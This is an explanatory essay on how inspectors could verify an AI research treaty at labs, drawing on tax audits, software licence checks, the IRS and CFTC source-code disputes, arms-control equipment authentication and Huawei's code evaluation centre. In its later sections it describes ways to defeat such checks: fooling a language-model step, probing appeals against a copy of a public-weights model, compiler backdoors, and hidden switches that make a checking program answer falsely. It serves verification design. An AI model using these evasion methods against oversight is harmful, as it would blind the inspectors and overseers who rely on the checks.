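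An *embedded audit module* is auditing code that runs inside the company's own system. Groomer and Murthy proposed a version for databases in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989). Their modules would check transactions as the system processed them and record any that broke rules defined by the auditor, who could then concentrate on reviewing those exceptions later. This is close to a standing query on an AI lab's job records that reports each matching job.

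Embedded modules have not become a standard part of business software. Debreceny, Gray and colleagues (2005), in *Embedded Audit Modules in Enterprise Resource Planning Systems*, asked suppliers of large business systems about them and found limited support, which the suppliers attributed to a lack of demand. The modules are also hard to secure, because they run on systems controlled by the company's administrators, who can usually change them, switch them off or route transactions around them. An auditor who trusts the administrators may accept this, but an inspector sent to check a rival state's lab could not.

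### Software vendors' licence checks

Companies that sell business software often check whether customers use more of it than they have paid for. Oracle, which sells database software, can audit a customer on 45 days' notice under its standard customer agreement. The customer has to run Oracle's measurement tools on its own servers and send back the results. The tools include scripts that record which products and options the customer has installed and used on a server.

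This arrangement gives the host more control than German tax law does. The vendor writes the program, but the customer runs it and can read the output before sending it. The vendor doesn't need to see the business data in the databases, and confidentiality terms in the contract protect what it receives.

The customer's control is also the main weakness, because a customer who can read a text file before sending it can usually edit it too. A sealed program could avoid this by digitally signing its answer. The host could then read the answer and check that it contained only the agreed output, but any change would invalidate the signature. The host could still refuse to send an unwelcome answer, so the agreement would have to treat a missing answer as a failure to comply.

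Disputes tend to be about how much information the vendor may ask for. The confectionery company Mars sued Oracle in California in 2015, complaining that Oracle wanted information about servers that did not run Oracle software. Mars had already supplied more than 230,000 pages of documents. The companies ended the case within months, without a ruling on how far the audit right extended. An AI lab and an inspector could easily have the same argument over a cluster that the lab considers irrelevant, so an agreement would have to define which machines a query covers.

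### American limits on reading source code

Tax and licence auditors mostly want records of what a company did, but American officials have sometimes also wanted the company's source code, the human-readable text of a program. US Department of Justice (2014) notes that source code may be valuable intellectual property and often contains trade secrets. In *United States v. Norwest Corp.* (1997), a federal appeals court let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, obtain tax-preparation software that a bank used under licence. Congress restricted such demands a year later.

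Under section 7612 of the US tax code, *Special procedures for summonses for computer software*, the IRS may demand the source code of tax-related software only if it can't reasonably check an item on a tax return from the company's books or by running the finished program on the relevant data. It must also identify the part of the code it needs and determine that its need outweighs the risk of exposing trade secrets. The owner can contest the demand in court.

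A company can't block the process by withholding the finished program. If the IRS formally requests the program and its data and doesn't get them within 180 days, the law treats the agency as having shown that it couldn't check the item another way and as having identified the source code it needs. The IRS must still weigh its need against the risk to trade secrets. AI inspectors could follow similar steps, first running a sealed query and then requesting a particular file. If the host obstructed the query, the inspector would have a stronger claim to the file.

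When the IRS does obtain software, IRS employees or outside experts read it under strict conditions:

- The IRS gives the owner the names of everyone who will have access, before they get it.
- Source code stays at the owner's premises unless the owner agrees or a court orders otherwise, and the owner provides the equipment for analysing it.
- The IRS numbers every copy. When the case ends, it returns or deletes them all, and everyone who had access certifies under penalty of perjury that they kept none.
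- Outside experts agree not to help develop software with a similar purpose for two years.

The two-year rule addresses the risk that an inspector will take a lab's ideas to a competitor. It applies to outsiders but not to government employees, and two years is a long time in AI research. Like the similar rule in the draft AI agreement, the ban on removing code doesn't stop a reader from memorising an idea.

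Section 7612 gives stronger protection to software that companies sell than to the unreleased code an AI lab would most want to protect. Its special test for demanding source code doesn't apply to criminal tax inquiries, or to software that a company acquired or developed mainly for its own use, which typically includes a lab's training code. The section's handling conditions apply more widely, and an IRS legal memorandum concludes that they cover requests for a taxpayer's custom-designed, proprietary software.

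### The dispute over trading code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, met strong resistance when it sought access to trading firms' source code. It proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in 2015 because a faulty trading program could disrupt a market within seconds. The first version would have required certain firms to keep a repository of their source code, with a history of changes, and make it available to the CFTC and the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

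Under this plan, government staff would have read the code themselves, without a shared analysis program, and the firms would have relied on the agency to keep it secret. Firms objected that the code contained their trading strategies and that hackers could steal it from a government computer. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, argued that the proposal took away firms' right to challenge a demand before handing over their property.

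In November 2016 the commission offered a compromise that would have required it to authorise each demand for source code by a subpoena or a procedure called a special call. Opponents still objected, partly because a special call would not have gone through a court. In 2020 the commission withdrew both versions. It replaced them with general principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading but create no new right to source code.

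AI labs would probably raise the same objections to a treaty that let inspectors read their code, and more forcefully if the inspectors reported to a rival government. A sealed program would address the objection about theft better than the CFTC's compromise did, since the code would stay in the lab and no official would read it. Giancarlo's objection would remain, because a lab would still want someone independent to hear its complaint before an improper query ran.

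### How far the precedent carries over

Audit practice provides good evidence that companies will accept outsiders' analysis of their electronic records as routine, but much less evidence that outsiders will accept an answer without seeing the data behind it. German tax officials can read the underlying entries, and financial auditors generally can too. IDEA was built to help auditors search data, so it doesn't need to hide anything from them. Even licence scripts, which leave most of the customer's data alone, return a detailed inventory.

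Tax offices can also rely on the state to enforce their demands. A German company that refuses access can appeal to a court, but it must obey the ruling. An AI lab's government might side with the lab, and the other party to the agreement could not use its own police or courts to force access. It could complain, impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but all of these would have serious downsides as responses to one missing log file.

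Bookkeeping has built-in checks that AI research lacks. Each sale in a seller's books should match a purchase in the buyer's, and payments appear in bank statements that neither company wrote. An auditor can use these records to find false or missing entries. A training experiment may leave no trace outside the lab except the electricity and chip time it used, and an inspector could learn little from those about which method the researchers were testing.

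Labs have no common format for their records either. One may describe its training runs in configuration files while another builds the settings into its code, and each can give the same technique a different internal name. A query written for one lab might not run at another, or might run but miss the relevant records. A standard description of job records would help with times, chip counts and user accounts, much as the standard audit file does with invoices. The program still could not use it to determine whether a job was restricted research, because job records have no field for that.

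## Turning a treaty rule into an agreed check

Before a program can check a rule on AI research, the host and the inspector have to agree on which recorded facts show whether a job broke the rule. This is easiest when the rule is a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues set such limits on training in their draft agreement and point out that they prevent disputes about wording.

The parties can disagree about how to apply even a numerical limit. The draft requires each state to report any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations within its jurisdiction, but a job record may show only how many chips the job used and for how long. The program has to multiply these by the chip's speed and by the share of that speed the job reached. Suppose a job used 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, for three days. At full speed, it performed 1.6 × 10²² operations,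 and the lab's government had to report it. At half speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, it performed 8.2 × 10²¹ and stayed under the limit. The parties also need a rule for adding up the jobs when a lab stops and restarts a training run, because each job might fall below the limit on its own.

Rules about research are much harder for a program to check. The draft restricts any improvement in training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. A program can't apply either phrase until someone defines it. The draft gives that task to a Research Controls division within its technical body. The division would interpret the categories and answer questions about their boundaries.

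For the example lab, the prohibited subject is decentralised training. The division might rule that a job matches if it meets three conditions:

- It changes a model's parameters.
- It runs on groups of chips joined by links slower than 25 gigabits per second, whether distance or software makes them slow.
- It does not serve an exempt application.

The draft uses 25 gigabits per second in its definition of a networked cluster. Mentioning software covers a researcher who simulates distant sites inside one building. The exemption exists because the draft permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and several hospitals might train a shared diagnostic model at separate sites to avoid pooling patient data. A lab's records might show whether the first two conditions are met, but someone still has to judge the job's purpose for the third.

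### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | What it can decide | What it tends to miss | What it tends to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter over job records | Chip numbers, duration, location, total operations | Work split into small jobs or logged under a false description | Large or unusual jobs with an innocent purpose |
| Pattern search and static analysis of code | Whether code contains a term, calls a function or sends certain data between machines | Code that someone has renamed or restructured | Comments, unused code, general-purpose libraries |
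| Comparison with known prohibited methods | Whether code closely resembles a reference example | New methods | Permitted methods that have parts in common with prohibited ones |
| Question that needs judgement | What a job was for, or how much an idea matters | Work with a plausible cover story | Unfamiliar or poorly documented work |

Filters need few resources and expose little, because they don't read the code. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes one that uses nine readings from Nvidia chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to tell whether a chip is training a model. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. An outside observer can do nearly as well with power draw alone. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports 2026 experiments that separated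 training from other work on a single chip with 97% accuracy.

Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to 30-second windows, not to whole jobs. An hour-long job contains 120 windows. If one flagged window were enough to flag the job, and errors were independent, the filter would wrongly flag about 98% of innocent hour-long jobs. If most of the windows had to be flagged, it would wrongly flag almost none. Real errors aren't independent, since an unusual job tends to look unusual throughout, but the calculation shows why the parties have to agree on the unit they are judging.

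Neither filter can show whether the training was permitted. Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be hard to enforce by classifying what chips are doing. A filter can still reduce the number of jobs that need a more intrusive check.

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. A tool might trace which functions a training script calls and where it sends the results. It can find an exchange of model updates between sites even if the programmer has renamed every function, as long as the flow of data stays recognisable. It can't show that anyone ran that code, so the program has to combine its findings with job records. Scher doesn't estimate how often such tools would make mistakes.

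Comparison with known methods can't identify new ones, just as the chemical inspectors' database can't identify a compound it doesn't contain. Scher also proposes reviewing training on monitored clusters for methods that are not already known. A group that developed a new algorithm on a small secret cluster would probably want to use it on a much larger one. If inspectors monitored the larger cluster, the review could expose the algorithm even though they never saw the research that produced it.

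For questions of judgement, the program needs a human or a language model to read the material. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a model that may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Without the "unsure" option, a reader would have to guess on borderline jobs.

A check can use all four methods in sequence, starting with the one that takes the least work. This saves work and limits what the later stages read, but a violation that one stage discards never reaches the next. If each of three stages keeps 98% of the violations it receives, about 94% remain after the third.

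### Writing a query for data the inspector can't see

The nonprofit OpenMined built PySyft, software that lets an outsider write an analysis of private data without seeing the data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial with the AI research group EleutherAI, which hosted a private set of more than 200,000 documents for training a language model. An outside evaluator wanted to know whether the documents contained information about certain biological agents, and the trial used three relatively benign examples: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

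The evaluator began with *mock data*, invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data, and submitted the code to EleutherAI, which could ask for changes before approving it to run on the real documents. EleutherAI then inspected the results and released a summary, but not the documents.

The search gave each document a score based on how often a term appeared in it and how rare the term was elsewhere.

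| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of returned documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% |
| "RSV" | 60% | 11% |

OpenMined thinks "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways. A search of an AI lab's code would have the same problem, since researchers abbreviate and invent names for their methods. The project could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. In an inspection, perhaps only the host would know that. EleutherAI concludes in its own account that evaluators should measure how well their program works before sending it, because they can't easily measure this on data they can't see.

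PySyft has also run on commercial data. A UK government case study, *OpenMined*, reports that four outside researchers used it to query records from the recommendation systems of Dailymotion and LinkedIn in a project that ended in November 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the researchers examined whether Dailymotion disproportionately promoted suggestive videos. They sent their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run, and the researchers found no such effect.

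The hosts in these deployments were friendly. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to then, the host could refuse any question, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important ones. The host could also have altered a result before releasing it. OpenMined says PySyft still needed to provide assurance that the host ran the specified program on the promised data.

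A later trial between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute came closer to an inspection, because both sides had to approve the code before it could run. They used a public model, GPT-2, and a public set of biology questions in place of secret ones.

### Testing on violations and look-alikes

For the example lab, the host would start the negotiation by describing how it stores job records, code and configuration files. It might then supply 5,000 invented jobs in the same format. The host has a reason to make this mock data tidier than the real records, or to leave out an awkward field, so the inspector could insist that the program first compare the structure of the two and answer "unsure" if they differ. The host may want to disguise some field names, since a setting named after an unpublished technique would reveal that the technique exists.

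The inspector then drafts the check and finds out what the format can't support. For example, the lab may not record the speed of the links between its chips. The inspector could instead look in the job's launch script for settings that slow the links, or ask the host to start recording link speeds next quarter.

Next, both sides add test cases to the mock data. The inspector adds violations, such as published decentralised training code, the same code with its structure changed, and an experiment that imitates distant sites. The host adds lawful cases that resemble violations, such as an ordinary training run split between neighbouring buildings, the hospitals' shared model, and a test of how the network performs with a broken cable. This division suits both sides, because the inspector wants the check to catch well-disguised violations and the host wants it to pass unusual but lawful work.

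If the check catches 95 of 100 planted violations, it probably detects between 89% and 98% of violations like those. The test is much weaker evidence of how well the check detects violation methods the inspector didn't think to plant.

Measuring the false-flag rate takes far larger tests. If a check flags none of *n* innocent jobs, the parties can be 95% confident only that its false-flag rate is below about 3/*n*. Testing 3,000 innocent jobs without a flag would put the limit at 0.1%. To get it down to one in a million, the parties would need three million innocent jobs, or seven and a half years of everything the example lab runs. They can't write that many realistic records by hand, and software-generated records may lack the oddities that cause false flags. The parties will therefore have to sign before they know the false-flag rate precisely, and the plan has to allow for errors.

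### The signed query plan

The *query plan* is the document that fixes the inputs, computation steps and permitted outputs. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, sets out a version for parties who distrust each other. It assumes that either side may try to learn more than agreed or make the program deviate from the plan, but that neither wants to be caught.

The plan in this design is an ordered list of steps. Each step is either ordinary code, which both parties sign word for word, or an instruction to a named language model whose weights are public. The steps run in three stages: checking that the question is within the agreed scope, answering it, and checking the answer before releasing it. According to the abstract of *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper on the same kind of design, the system never evaluates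 a question outside the scope, and any change of scope needs new signatures from both parties.

In the post's worked example, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and an AI lab may ask only what share of them concerns work. The program classifies the messages and releases only totals, with a minimum group size of three. The demonstration runs from start to finish, but anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody had tested it by trying to break its protections when the post appeared.

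A plan for the example lab would list the quarter's job records, code and configuration files as inputs, along with the hashes the lab handed over each evening. It would give every threshold as a number and state what the program does with an unreadable record. The final step would be ordinary code that can output only "no", "yes" or "unsure". If someone fooled a language model earlier in the process, the answer might be wrong, but the program still couldn't send out a file.

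Requiring two signatures stops inspectors from expanding a query without the host's agreement, but it also lets the host block a necessary change. If researchers elsewhere published a new form of decentralised training that the current check would miss, the lab could spend months objecting to the wording of an update. A provision in Scher and colleagues' draft might help. It lets the technical body's director change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. An agreement could treat urgent changes to query plans the same way, although the host would then have to run a check it hadn't approved.

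Signing also tells the host exactly what the inspector will look for, which gives a dishonest lab time to prepare.

### Why a small error rate produces so many false alarms

Two numbers summarise the quality of a check. The *detection rate* is the probability that the check flags a real violation, and the *false-flag rate* is the probability that it flags something innocent. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) uses both in its proposal for auditing a network of independently owned computers.

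Suppose the finished check for the example lab has a detection rate of 95% and a false-flag rate of 0.1%. The lab ran 100,000 jobs in the quarter, and ten of them broke the rule. On average, the check would flag 9.5 of those ten jobs and about 100 of the 99,990 that complied, so only about 9% of the flags would be correct.

A lab that had broken no rules would also get about 100 flags, so an inspector who received only a "yes" or "no" could not tell the two labs apart.

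OpenMined's search for "RSV" shows the same effect in real data. It returned about 60 documents, or 0.03% of the total, and nearly nine in ten of those were irrelevant. The search wrongly returned fewer than three in every 10,000 irrelevant documents, a lower false-flag rate than the example lab's, but relevant documents were so rare that most of the results were still errors.

For a lab with *N* innocent jobs and a false-flag rate of *f*, the chance of at least one false flag in a quarter is

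1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or approximately 1 − e^(−*fN*),

if the errors are independent. With a false-flag rate of one in a million, *fN* is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5%. A check a thousand times more accurate on innocent jobs than the one in the example would still wrongly accuse an innocent lab in about one quarter in ten. Over a year, the chance is about one in three. If the agreement covered 20 such labs and all of them complied, inspectors could expect about two false accusations every quarter.

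In practice, errors would come in clusters. If a team runs the same harmless script 500 times, the check will probably flag either every run or none. An innocent lab would then have more quarters without flags than the formula predicts, and some quarters with hundreds of flags. The program should group jobs that use the same code, so one explanation can clear all of them.

### Thresholds and a second stage

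The program could make fewer false accusations by answering "yes" only when the number of flags is unusually high. An innocent lab averages 100 flags, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about ten. If the program answered "yes" at 118 flags or more, it would do so wrongly for an innocent lab in about 4% of quarters, but it would catch the lab with ten violations only about 21% of the time. A lab would have to run about 36 violating jobs in a quarter for the program to catch it 95% of the time.

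This threshold also depends on knowing how many false flags to expect. A lab whose lawful work resembles decentralised training might average 200 flags and fail every quarter. A lab with more ordinary work might average 50, so it could hide dozens of violations without reaching the threshold. A count of flags is therefore a poor basis for an accusation, though a sudden rise might justify a closer look.

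The parties could instead make the test for each job stricter. Rahman and Tajdari's filter gives a probability that a chip is training a model, and users can choose how high it must be before the filter flags the chip. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false positives than a cloud provider would. The inspector and the host would disagree about the threshold in the same way.

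The inspector needs to catch only one of the ten jobs to know that the rule was broken. If the program had only a 26% chance of catching each one, it would still have a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided the misses were independent. The parties could therefore accept a much lower detection rate in return for fewer false flags. But ten experiments by the same researcher probably share much of their code, and a check that misses one may well miss them all. A lower detection rate also gives little protection against a single large violation.

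A second stage is a better solution. The first check reduces 100,000 jobs to about 110, and a slower, more careful check then examines those. For an innocent lab to pass 19 quarters out of 20, the second check can wrongly confirm at most about one in 2,000 of the innocent jobs it examines. This is still a demanding standard, especially since the first check has already wrongly flagged those jobs.

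The second check can be less accurate if it only refers jobs to a human. Suppose it wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent jobs and correctly confirms 95% of the violations that reach it. About one innocent job and nine violations would remain. The program would return "unsure", and a named inspector would read those ten jobs at the lab under managed access before anyone made an accusation. An innocent lab would have to show the inspector about one job a quarter. Without the second check, it would have to show about 100, the ones that most resembled prohibited research.

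### Clearing a wrongly flagged job

The host usually has more information about a flagged job than the program does. *Auditor-in-a-Box* uses this information in an appeals procedure that runs inside the sealed system. The post argues that if a flag is wrong, some fact must show why, and the host has every reason to supply it.

After a flag, the host has a fixed period to respond. It can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that triggered the flag, and have the program run again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would explain the flag. For example, if the program mistook an internal product name for the name of a public figure, a second question could establish what the name refers to. The program evaluates both kinds of appeal under instructions that the parties have signed, so the inspector doesn't see the underlying records.

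In the example lab, the check might flag the test of a broken network cable because the job ran over very slow links. The host could propose the question "Did this job change any model's parameters?" If the job's code and measurements show that it didn't, the program withdraws the flag. The parties could write common questions like this into the plan from the start, so that the program checks them automatically.

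Corrections are riskier than questions when the host may be lying. A host that edits a record until the flag disappears may be removing evidence. The edited record would also no longer match the hash the lab handed over earlier. A safer rule would keep the original record and let the host attach a note, which the program would treat as the host's claim until other records supported it.

The post's reasoning is also a little too optimistic. An innocent researcher may have kept poor notes, leaving nothing in the records to explain the flag. In other cases the parties agree on the facts but disagree about the rule. If the lab split an ordinary training run between buildings 30 kilometres apart, a second question can confirm the distance, but it can't settle whether the agreement prohibits the job. The Research Controls division would have to decide, and its decision should go into the next version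 of the plan.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests that, if appeals are available, the parties can make the check more sensitive and tolerate more false flags. That works only while the number of false flags stays manageable. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the example lab would have about 100 jobs to explain each quarter. At 1%, it would have about 1,000, or roughly 16 every working day. A commenter on the post warned that a program rigged by one side could raise a false flag whenever the lab used a particular secret technique. The lab would win its appeal, but the flag would already have revealed that it used the technique.

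Appeals also let a dishonest host experiment by submitting one explanation after another, or a series of slightly different edits, until something persuaded the program to withdraw a correct flag. The post proposes a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The log records every rejected question and every appeal, including rejected ones, and summarizes each successful appeal in a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name". A host that was searching for a weakness would leave a long series of failures, unlike an honest host, whose occasional corrections should succeed at the first attempt.

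The parties could add a limit, such as two appeals for each flagged job before a human inspector looks at it. Neither measure reveals experiments the host runs elsewhere. The design uses language models with public weights so that both sides can examine them. The host can therefore run an identical copy on its own computers, try thousands of explanations, and submit only the one that works.

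## How both sides come to trust the program

A signed query plan sets out what a program should do. Before relying on an answer, each side has to check that the program at the lab does that and nothing else. According to *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018), arms control specialists had by then worked on the same problem for 30 years, mostly with nuclear warheads in mind. They found that the problem becomes harder when the equipment contains programmable parts.

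### Two checks on the same equipment

Tolk (2007) describes two checks in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*. In *authentication*, the inspector confirms that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it to falsify the result. In *certification*, the host confirms that the equipment reveals no sensitive information. Brotz points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that both checks amount to confirming that the equipment performs the agreed functions and no others.

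An inspector at an AI lab would look for extra functions that could produce a false "no", while the host would look for any that could send out a secret. Either side can examine a machine thoroughly in its own workshop, but the other side can't see what happens there. Both sides therefore want to be the last to handle the machine, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, but only one can be.

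Brotz treats equipment as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it, even if it is a standard commercial product. If a lab buys an ordinary server and keeps it in a locked room for a week before the inspection, the inspector should trust it no more than a server the lab built itself.

The host usually has the stronger position. MacArthur and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, note that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the inspector gets only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They expect this imbalance to be reduced because either side can veto the design and the two states will swap roles on the next visit. The prospect of a return visit would restrain a government more than an AI lab, which has no inspectors to send.

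### Choosing among identical copies

The Los Alamos researchers propose a procedure that lets both sides gain confidence without either having the last private access to the machine in use:

1. Engineers from both sides design the equipment together. Neither side may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and satisfies itself that none of them can leak.
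3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. The two sides store the rest under joint seals as spares.
4. The inspector examines the copies at home, taking them apart if necessary, and compares them with the agreed design.
5. The two sides jointly test the copy that stayed behind.
6. They use that copy for the inspection.

The host can accept any choice the inspector makes because it has already examined every copy. The copies that leave the country have never measured anything secret, so they contain no secrets. Tolk notes that inspectors can't use this method on a device that has already measured a sensitive item.

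Suppose the two sides make ten copies and the inspector takes three home. If the host has secretly altered one, the inspector has a 3/10 chance of taking it home, or *k*/*n* when the inspector takes *k* of *n* copies. The alteration helps the host only if the inspector chooses that copy for the inspection, which happens one time in ten. The host is therefore three times as likely to hand the inspector evidence of cheating as to benefit from the alteration. If the host altered one copy in each of four quarterly batches, the inspector would have a 76% chance of taking home at least one altered copy.

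Altering more copies barely improves the host's chances:

| Copies altered, out of ten | Inspector uses an altered copy and takes home only clean ones | Inspector takes home at least one altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 8 or more | 0% | 100% |

An inspector who wants better odds has to take more copies home, so the two sides have to build more and the host has to examine more. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can become cumbersome and expensive.

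The figures in the table also depend on the inspector recognising an altered copy after taking it apart. If the inspector's laboratory notices the change only half the time, the chance of catching a single altered copy falls from 30% to 15%. Choosing copies at random gives no protection against a flaw in the agreed design, because every copy has it.

In an earlier paper, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues say that random selection changes the authentication problem but doesn't solve it. The inspector gains time and privacy for the examination, but must be sure the copy left behind doesn't change. This is hard when the copy is a large machine in the host's building, far from the border. Joint testing is also limited, because a realistic test of a warhead detector needs kilograms of nuclear material, and the researchers could not think of a way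 to put a known sample inside without the host knowing which one it was.

The 2012 procedure assumes that both states are committed to the agreement. It was still a proposal, and the researchers acknowledged that the practicalities of random selection were not well understood.

In a newer design from Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, the host supplies the hardware that handles sensitive measurements and the inspector supplies the software that runs on it (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*). The same division would suit an AI lab, which will want to keep its records on its own computers. The host would still have to check the inspector's program for leaks, and the inspector would need evidence that the host's computer was running it.

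### Builds that anyone can repeat

Programs are easier to compare than machines. They are easy to copy, and a hash covers every bit of the file, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on a sample. It also matters much less who handled the file last, since any change would give it a different hash. The hash still has to be computed on a computer that both sides trust, and that trust depends on the hardware.

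A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not what they do. The two sides would review the source code, but the lab would run the machine code that a program called a *compiler* produces from it. According to Brotz, comparing source code with machine code requires special tools and usually leaves some doubt.

A *reproducible build* removes most of that doubt. The parties agree on the source code, the compiler version and every relevant setting, so that anyone who compiles the program this way gets the same file, bit for bit. The host compiles the program on its own computer, the inspector does the same at home, and they compare hashes. Small details, such as the current time written into the file by the compiler, can make the hashes differ, so developers have to find and remove them.

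*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a service that passes messages between AI coding tools and the companies whose models they use. The service's operator publishes the source code, the build recipe and the resulting hash, signs all three, and enters them in a public log that nobody can edit. Before sending any data, a user reviews the code, rebuilds it, and checks that the hash matches.

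Both the host and the inspector would sign the sealed program. A shared log would especially help the host, who could use it to check that every lab received the same program and that no lab was targeted with a version containing an added leak.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

British telephone networks used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the UK government wanted to know what the software in it did. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports that Huawei owned the centre, but its 39 staff needed the security clearance that British intelligence officers hold. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.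 The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

The arrangement was a form of managed access that met both sides' security requirements. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that UK government security teams and Huawei's headquarters had both approved the centre's new building when it moved in 2018. Huawei accredited the building to hold all of the company's source code.

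Letting vetted experts read the code was easier than showing that the networks ran the same code. The centre first tried to match the source code to the software in use in 2011, but failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the source code. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016. By 2018 the centre had a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other software in their networks.

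In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board attributed the problem to how Huawei built its software. Engineers compiled products on machines that still contained remnants of earlier builds. Some of their compilers were out of date and could produce different results from the same source code. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The government had been asking Huawei to manage this better since 2010, and Huawei had rejected the centre's 2016 report on the subject.

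The code could also mislead a reader. In one product, the reviewers found a safe memory-copying function redefined as an unsafe one, so a line that appeared to call the safe version actually called the unsafe one. The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but with so many accidental defects, a deliberate one would be hard to spot.

The position improved during 2019, when the centre matched source code to software for eight product builds, although the standard was equivalence rather than bit-for-bit identity. The board accepted that the centre had inspected the software in those products, but described the matching as a special project for the UK and doubted that Huawei would sustain it. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again reported eight matched builds. Huawei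 had by then promised to provide equivalence for official releases of all the network products it sold in the UK from December 2020.

Outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise, because the government has not published the board's annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. The question also matters less now because the UK decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks by 2027, as reported in Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*.

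The board considered this kind of matching a normal by-product of modern software engineering. A 2020 post on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, argued that singling out Huawei was unfair because hardly anyone achieved such matching for real operating systems or device software.

A sealed program should be much easier to match because it would be small and new, and the parties could refuse to sign it until both had reproduced it. Multiple versions might still be a problem, as they were for the centre, which in 2019 had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. AI labs keep their records in different formats, so inspectors could need a separate program for each lab. It would be better to use one shared program and write a small converter for each lab's records, although both sides would have to review the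 converters too.

### A trap in the compiler

Two people who compile the same source code may get identical files that both contain a flaw inserted by the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how this could happen. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles one particular program. The attacker also makes it insert both alterations whenever it compiles the compiler's own source code. The attacker can then delete the changes from that source code. Anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong, but each new version of the compiler will still contain both alterations.

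In an inspection, the altered compiler would insert the back door into the sealed program, which might then answer "no" whenever a certain user name appeared in the records. If the host and the inspector both used that compiler, their hashes would match.

The usual defence against a backdoor in a compiler requires a second compiler from an independent source. The inspector uses it to compile the suspect compiler's published source code, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor and its builds are reproducible, it will produce exactly the same file when it compiles its own source code. The inspector should investigate any difference between the two files. If they are identical, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the independent compiler contains the same backdoor.

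The United States and China could each supply one of the compilers, since they would be unlikely to cooperate on a trap. Tolk also recommends buying compilers anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which copy to alter. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, 2016) favours common, intensively tested hardware and software over the one-off systems researchers have usually built for warhead inspections. The same reasoning supports using a popular compiler, because many other people have reasons to look for faults in it.

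### Code that looks innocent

Once both sides trust the compiler, they depend on their review of the source code. Xie and colleagues stress that confirming which code is running doesn't show that the code is harmless.

Testing will not reveal a deliberate trap either. Tolk describes a "hidden switch", which makes equipment work correctly during tests and give altered results in real use. A sealed program might answer correctly until it read a job named with a particular string of 12 letters and digits. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ such strings, so trying them all at a million a second would take about 150,000 years.

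Reviewers can look for a switch in the source code, but a good programmer can disguise it. In the Underhanded C Contest (2015), entrants wrote a program in the C language for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The program had to compare a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum with a reference and answer only "yes" or "no". It had to work properly in general, but answer "yes" to a fake warhead under conditions the host could arrange. Entries scored more if they were short and readable, and if the switch could pass for an honest mistake.

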